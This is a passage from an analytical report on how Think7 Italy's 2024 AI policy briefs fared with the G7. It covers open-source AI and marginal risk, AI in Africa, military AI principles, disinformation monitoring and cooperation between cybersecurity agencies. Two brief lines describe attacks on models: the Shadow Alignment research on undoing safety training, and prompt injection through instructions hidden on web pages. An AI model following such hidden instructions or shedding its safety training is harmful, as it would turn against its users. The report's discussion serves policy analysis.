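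The brief acknowledges that smaller developers need more data to compete with the big companies, while many writers, artists and ordinary people don't want anyone to train AI on their work or personal information. To reconcile these interests, it proposes running important datasets as a commons, in which the people concerned share in decisions about access. It cites Wikimedia, the movement behind Wikipedia, as an example of a resource that a community governs globally. Licences and opt-outs can also protect rights, but few developers had adopted them and the rules differed between countries.

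The third recommendation is that governments support open-source AI, meaning models and components that anyone can use and adapt. They would give open projects priority for funding, publish as much publicly funded work as possible, and favour open-source software in their purchasing. Warso and Tarkowski expect this to help new companies and let outsiders check how models work. Some of the brief's contributors come from organisations that build or promote open AI, including EleutherAI.

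Critics had warned that open models could help people make biological or chemical weapons or spread disinformation. The brief argues that most of these claims lacked evidence, though fake intimate images were a notable exception. It proposes judging open models by their marginal risk, which is the harm they add beyond what closed models and existing tools such as web search make possible. It also argues that closed models can be dangerous and that safety researchers need open models to study.

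Marginal risk is a sensible test, but the answer changes as models improve. A 2024 model may add little risk beyond that of a web search, but a far more capable successor could add more, and a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. One of the brief's own examples of useful safety research on open models is *Shadow Alignment*, a 2023 paper on how easily people can undo a model's safety training. That supports research access, but it is also a reason for caution about releasing the most capable models.

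T7 Italy adopted neither the public datasets nor the preference for open source.

### AI education and the African Union

None of the 23 T7 briefs was about AI in Africa. One, from TF1, dealt with the G7 and Africa, but its subject was peace efforts. Three of the communiqué's recommendations mention Africa, but none of the three mentions AI. They are for the G7 to seek African views on global challenges, support African centres for health innovation and manufacturing, and keep international lenders financing infrastructure in Africa.

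Half of one recommendation by Gerundino and colleagues comes closest to a T7 proposal on the subject. They want the people who build AI to study ethics and the humanities as well as engineering, and they ask the G7 to bring large technology companies and universities together for this purpose. They also suggest that the G7 work more closely with the African Union on what they call an agile governance model for AI education, meaning one meant to help anticipate problems.

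They start from an index of how ready governments are to use AI in public services, in which sub-Saharan Africa was among the lowest-scoring regions. They connect the low scores with schooling. Africa has 182 million of the world's 763 million adults who lack literacy skills, and they put educational attrition there at 20% for ages 6 to 11, 33% for ages 12 to 14 and 60% for ages 15 to 17.

The remedy is a poor fit for these figures. A university course that combines AI with philosophy won't reach a child who left school at 12, and the brief includes no programme, budget or partner institution for the work with the African Union. T7 Italy kept the idea of interdisciplinary education but left out the African Union.

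### The AI Hub for Sustainable Development

The G7's main project on AI in Africa, the AI Hub, came from the Italian government. In their brief, Warso and Tarkowski call it a proposal of the Italian presidency and ask that it build up computing power for AI in the public interest. The T7 communiqué doesn't mention the Hub or include their request. The G7 leaders endorsed the Hub in Apulia, and it opened in Rome in June 2025 with the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) as Italy's partner.

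The Hub's largest plan is the AI 10 Billion Initiative, which it launched with the African Development Bank in Nairobi in February 2026. According to UNDP (2026), the partners will look for ways to raise productivity in each country, prepare projects for financing, and bring in investors. They aim to mobilise $1 billion a year for ten years and contribute to 25 million jobs. In October 2026 they were still inviting governments and investors to join, and planned to start with five countries and reach twenty by the end of 2027.

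Smaller projects have made more progress. In June 2026, African AI developers signed seven partnerships with Italian and other European companies at a technology park in Bologna, according to *Seven African-European AI Partnerships Signed in Bologna* (Whitehead, 2026). The arrangement gives start-ups from across Africa the chance to use resources at the park, according to *ia europa-africa*, a report by the Italian news agency Aise. The park houses Leonardo, one of Europe's most powerful supercomputers, so this may be the closest the Hub has come to what the T7 brief recommended. In September, the Hub, the African Development Bank, Google and the training company Apolitical launched a free AI course for African public officials, according to allAfrica's *African Development Bank Group and Partners Launch Free Ai Training* (2026).

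Italy has also promised 10 billion Kenyan shillings, somewhat under $100 million, for computing and other infrastructure in 14 countries, according to Capital FM's *Italy Commits Sh10 Billion to Ai Infrastructure in Africa* (2026). It is unclear how much of this, if any, will pass through the Hub. In October 2026 UNDP signed a partnership on African AI with the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI* (Whitehead, 2026) gives access to computing power as the partnership's stated priority. African developers still didn't have enough computing power more than two years after the T7 brief.

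## Advice on military AI, disinformation and cybersecurity

Three T7 briefs dealt mainly with AI and security. The briefs on military AI and on disinformation came from TF1, which Antonio Missiroli of ISPI led, but people at other institutes wrote them. The brief on cybersecurity came from TF4. T7 Italy took one recommendation from each. Governments later created a cybersecurity group much like the one the briefs describe, but Italy had announced plans for it before the briefs came out.

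### Principles for military AI

No global framework covers military AI from design to use, as Jagtiani and Sabatino point out in *G7-led Principles for Military AI Governance* (2024). The G7's Code of Conduct contains nothing specific on defence, and only four G7 members (Canada, France, the United Kingdom and the United States) had their own military AI strategy.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as military AI. A submarine is plainly a weapon, but software that recognises objects in images has civilian uses as well as military ones. Armed forces also use AI for logistics, personnel and intelligence. Jagtiani and Sabatino therefore reject an outright ban as impractical, but they see four dangers:

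- AI could speed up combat until people can no longer react in time.
- Governments may misjudge an opponent whose strength depends on software.
- Leaders may act more aggressively if they think AI weapons are precise and put fewer lives at risk.
- Biased training data may cause deadly errors, such as a system that fails to recognise a person as human.

Despite its title, the brief contains few principles. Military AI should comply with international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), human commanders should remain accountable, and states should assess risks and reduce bias and accidents. The brief leaves the rest to a G7 task force that would dissolve after a year. The plan has four steps:

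1. The task force agrees on a definition that covers supporting uses such as logistics as well as the selection of targets.
2. It sets out the risks that the rules should address.
3. It develops shared principles, with advice from companies, technical experts and civil society. Officials from selected partner countries could attend its meetings.
4. The G7 then seeks wider agreement on controls. These would include limits on access to technology for those who don't follow the principles, and rules on how AI systems signal that they are escalating force.

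The case for starting with the G7 is that its members accounted for almost 55% of the world's defence spending in 2023 and six of the seven belong to NATO. But China and Russia are not members. Allies can agree among themselves to test their systems properly, while a rule on signalling escalation works only if the adversary understands it too. Jagtiani and Sabatino think other countries will be more likely to join once the G7 agrees. That is plausible for friendly states, but rivals could see the limits on technology as an attempt to preserve a military lead. One year also seems a short time to define something that Jagtiani and Sabatino call ambiguous.

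T7 Italy kept the task force but changed its purpose. In the brief, studying the ethical and social effects of battlefield AI is an additional job that the task force "can also" do, whereas in the communiqué it is the only job. The communiqué omits the definition, the principles, the time limit and the controls, so the task force would have had no agreed rules for assessing military AI.

### Military AI after Apulia

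In their Apulia communiqué of June 2024, the G7 leaders recognised the need for a framework for responsible development and use of military AI, and encouraged more states to endorse two existing texts. One was a political declaration that the United States had launched in February 2023. The other was the Call to Action from the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague that same month. Both were more than a year older than T7's advice. The leaders didn't announce a task force on military AI. They thanked the engagement groups for their "inputs" but named no group or idea, which is very weak evidence of influence.

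In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, which affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle and asked the Secretary-General to gather states' views. The resolution created no controls, but it was closer to the broad, multilateral approach that Jagtiani and Sabatino wanted in the long run.

Support for the REAIM documents rose in 2024 and then fell.

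| Summit | Document | Countries endorsing | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, 45 later | No |

The figures for the first two summits come from RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that 85 countries attended the A Coruña summit and 35 signed the joint declaration. Its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. The Spanish government's list of endorsements, REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), later reached 45 and includes every G7 country except the United States.

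Delegates told Waldersee (2026), who covered the summit for Reuters, that tensions between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign. The 2026 result also weakens the argument for starting with the G7, because a G7 agreement needs American support and would probably have faced the same problem by then.

### Disinformation as a cybersecurity problem

*Mitigating AI-Generated Disinformation* (De Agostini, Catena and Autolitano, 2024) uses the term "synthetic disinformation" for the convincing false content that generative AI can produce quickly. People who made deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings) once had to write the dialogue themselves, but a language model can now write it from an outline and tailor it to a particular audience. The paper's main concern is foreign governments that use such material to interfere in elections and wars.

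The brief's examples include a fake video in which Ukraine's president told his soldiers to surrender, and a recording in which a Slovak party leader seemed to discuss vote rigging. These cases show that people make and spread deepfakes, but not that the fakes changed how anyone voted or fought. The brief cites researchers who consider such fears exaggerated, but it doesn't answer them in detail. It also counts a model's accidental errors as disinformation, although the term usually requires an intent to deceive.

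The main argument is that attackers often combine hacking with disinformation, but governments assign the two problems to different offices. In Germany, for instance, the interior ministry coordinates the response to disinformation, while the national cybersecurity agency, the BSI, has a very limited role. De Agostini and colleagues want governments to borrow methods from cybersecurity, such as shared databases of known weaknesses, partnerships with companies and "defence in depth", meaning several layers of protection that back each other up.

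For disinformation, these layers would include human and AI monitors that check facts and authenticity. The brief also asks the G7 to:

- set up a permanent working group of national cybersecurity agencies;
- share research and tools for detecting AI-generated content;
- teach the public to recognise disinformation, much as companies train staff to spot fraudulent emails;
- encourage standards for labelling AI-generated content;
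- prepare its Rapid Response Mechanism, which coordinates members' responses to foreign threats to democracy, for AI-generated disinformation.

T7 Italy reduced this to a recommendation to use existing cyber expertise and promote platforms on which people and AI check authenticity and facts.

### Mistakes and lawful speech

The comparison with cybersecurity fails in an important way. Engineers can usually show that software has a flaw, but people may reasonably disagree about whether a political claim is false, and many false claims are lawful in a democracy. De Agostini and colleagues nevertheless want monitors to intervene before false information spreads or remove it afterwards.

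Even a fairly accurate system would make many mistakes. Suppose that 1% of 10 million posts are false, and that the monitors catch 90% of those but also flag 5% of the genuine posts:

- false posts flagged: 100,000 × 0.90 = 90,000
- genuine posts flagged: 9,900,000 × 0.05 = 495,000

About 85% of the flagged posts would be genuine. The numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever false posts are a small share of the total. Human reviewers could correct the errors, but in this example they would have to read 585,000 posts, and the brief itself warns that AI produces false content faster than people can check it.

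The brief doesn't address this objection. It doesn't specify who would run the monitoring, what standard of proof would apply or how someone could appeal a removal. Its proposal for labels is safer, because a label can show where a video came from without anyone having to rule on whether its message is true. T7 Italy's version is also milder, since it mentions checking but not blocking or removal, though it doesn't identify who would do the checking.

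In Apulia, the G7 leaders promised to counter foreign manipulation in ways that respect human rights, and to support freedom of expression and independent media. They asked ministers to add a collective response framework to the Rapid Response Mechanism by the end of 2024, which would include publicly exposing foreign operations. They also called on technology companies to do more against the abuse of AI in such campaigns. The leaders' communiqué contains no plan for joint monitoring platforms. Their decision to strengthen the Rapid Response Mechanism is poor evidence that they were following T7, because the mechanism already existed and appears only in the brief, not in T7's communiqué.

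### Exchanges between cybersecurity agencies

In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity*, Autolitano (2024) argues that the G7 had given too little attention to AI's benefits for defenders. Language models can help an organisation rank its risks, filter dangerous websites, detect unusual activity and build decoys that lure attackers. There was less research on how they could help an organisation recover after an attack.

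The brief sets these benefits against three groups of risks taken from the BSI. Models can invent facts or write insecure code. Criminals can use them to produce malware and fraudulent emails. Attackers can also manipulate the models, for example by hiding instructions on a web page, which a model then reads and follows.

Autolitano recommends regular, informal meetings of the G7's cybersecurity agencies, led by the agency of the country holding the presidency. The agencies would share information on AI-related threats and weaknesses, work on security standards and discuss a common indicator of how trustworthy AI products are. The brief also proposes laboratories where governments and companies would test AI together, and better security training for developers.

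The indicator would combine technical security with social, economic and geopolitical factors. This could be a mistake, because buyers need to know whether a product failed a security test or comes from a country the government distrusts, and a single score might hide that.

T7 Italy adopted the regular exchanges and joint research but left out the laboratories. It also changed what the agencies would assess from AI products to "digital service providers", which makes the problem worse because a reputable company can still release an insecure product.

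### Where the G7 cybersecurity group came from

The G7 now has a cybersecurity working group that closely fits both briefs. Members created it in 2024 on the initiative of the Italian presidency, according to *The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group*, a page by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI. National agencies meet regularly under the authority of the country holding the presidency, and AI is one of the subjects they discuss.

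However, Bruno Frattasi, the head of Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency, had already proposed a "permanent structured group" at a conference in Rome and reported positive feedback from other agencies, according to Decode39's *Rome looks to build G-7 cybersec group* (2024). He expected results in May. The group first met on 16 May, two days after the T7 summit ended, and the leaders welcomed it as "newly established" in June. T7's advice is therefore very unlikely to have caused the group's creation, even though the match is unusually specific.

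T7 may instead have taken the idea from governments. Autolitano wrote the cybersecurity brief and co-wrote the one on disinformation. Both list her affiliation as CASSIS, a research centre at the University of Bonn, but CASSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity*, a notice about the brief, also describes her as a policy officer at the BSI. Frattasi had visited the BSI's head in Bonn in late February to discuss topics including the agenda for the May meeting. There is no evidence that Autolitano knew of these talks, but her BSI connection is a simpler explanation for the similarity than T7's influence on governments.

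The first meeting covered both AI and disinformation. Frattasi described AI as a threat and a defensive weapon, and the agencies discussed interference in the coming European elections, according to Decode39's *First G7 cyber group agrees on info-sharing to defend democracies*. They promised to share more information about major threats. The meeting briefly combined work on cybersecurity and disinformation, as De Agostini and colleagues had asked. That combination doesn't seem to have lasted, since disinformation is not among the group's four priorities for 2026.

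According to Decode39's *Italy’s G7 drive for unified cyber resilience*, the work on AI continued in two parts, one on the security of the AI supply chain and the other on protection against malicious generative AI. The first led to a guide to the minimum contents of a "software bill of materials" for AI, which is a list of a system's components. If someone discovers a flaw in one component, the list helps users find out whether their system contains that component. The Italian and German agencies negotiated the guide, as ANSSI's *G7* (2026) reports, and the group published it in May 2026. The guide took two years and is more concrete than anything in T7's recommendation.

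### AI and cyberattacks in 2026

By 2026 the agencies were also worried about AI that finds flaws in software. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) warned in its declaration of 27 May that attackers were using language models as weapons and that AI systems had become valuable targets. It called for secure software and efficient patching, starting with the most critical weaknesses. Fast repairs matter more than before because the same AI tools can help defenders fix a flaw or attackers exploit it.

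Three weeks later, at their summit in Evian, the leaders asked the G7's "cyber expert group" to share more information and identify best practices in response to the most advanced AI models. They also encouraged more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies and existing G7 groups (G7, *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth*, 2026). Despite its similar name, the expert group is separate from the group that first met in Rome. It advises finance ministers and central bank governors on the security of the financial system, and had already issued a statement on AI and cybersecurity the previous September (G7 Cyber Expert Group, 2025).

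Regular exchanges between agencies were thus still on the agenda two years after T7 had recommended them. A new problem arose on 12 June, days before the summit, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its most advanced models on national security grounds and the company shut them down worldwide, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026). In Evian, the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models (iTnews, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*).

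Neither Autolitano nor T7 Italy had dealt with this kind of access. Agencies can exchange warnings without it, but they can't independently test a model that another government may withdraw without notice. The United States is due to chair the cybersecurity group in 2027.
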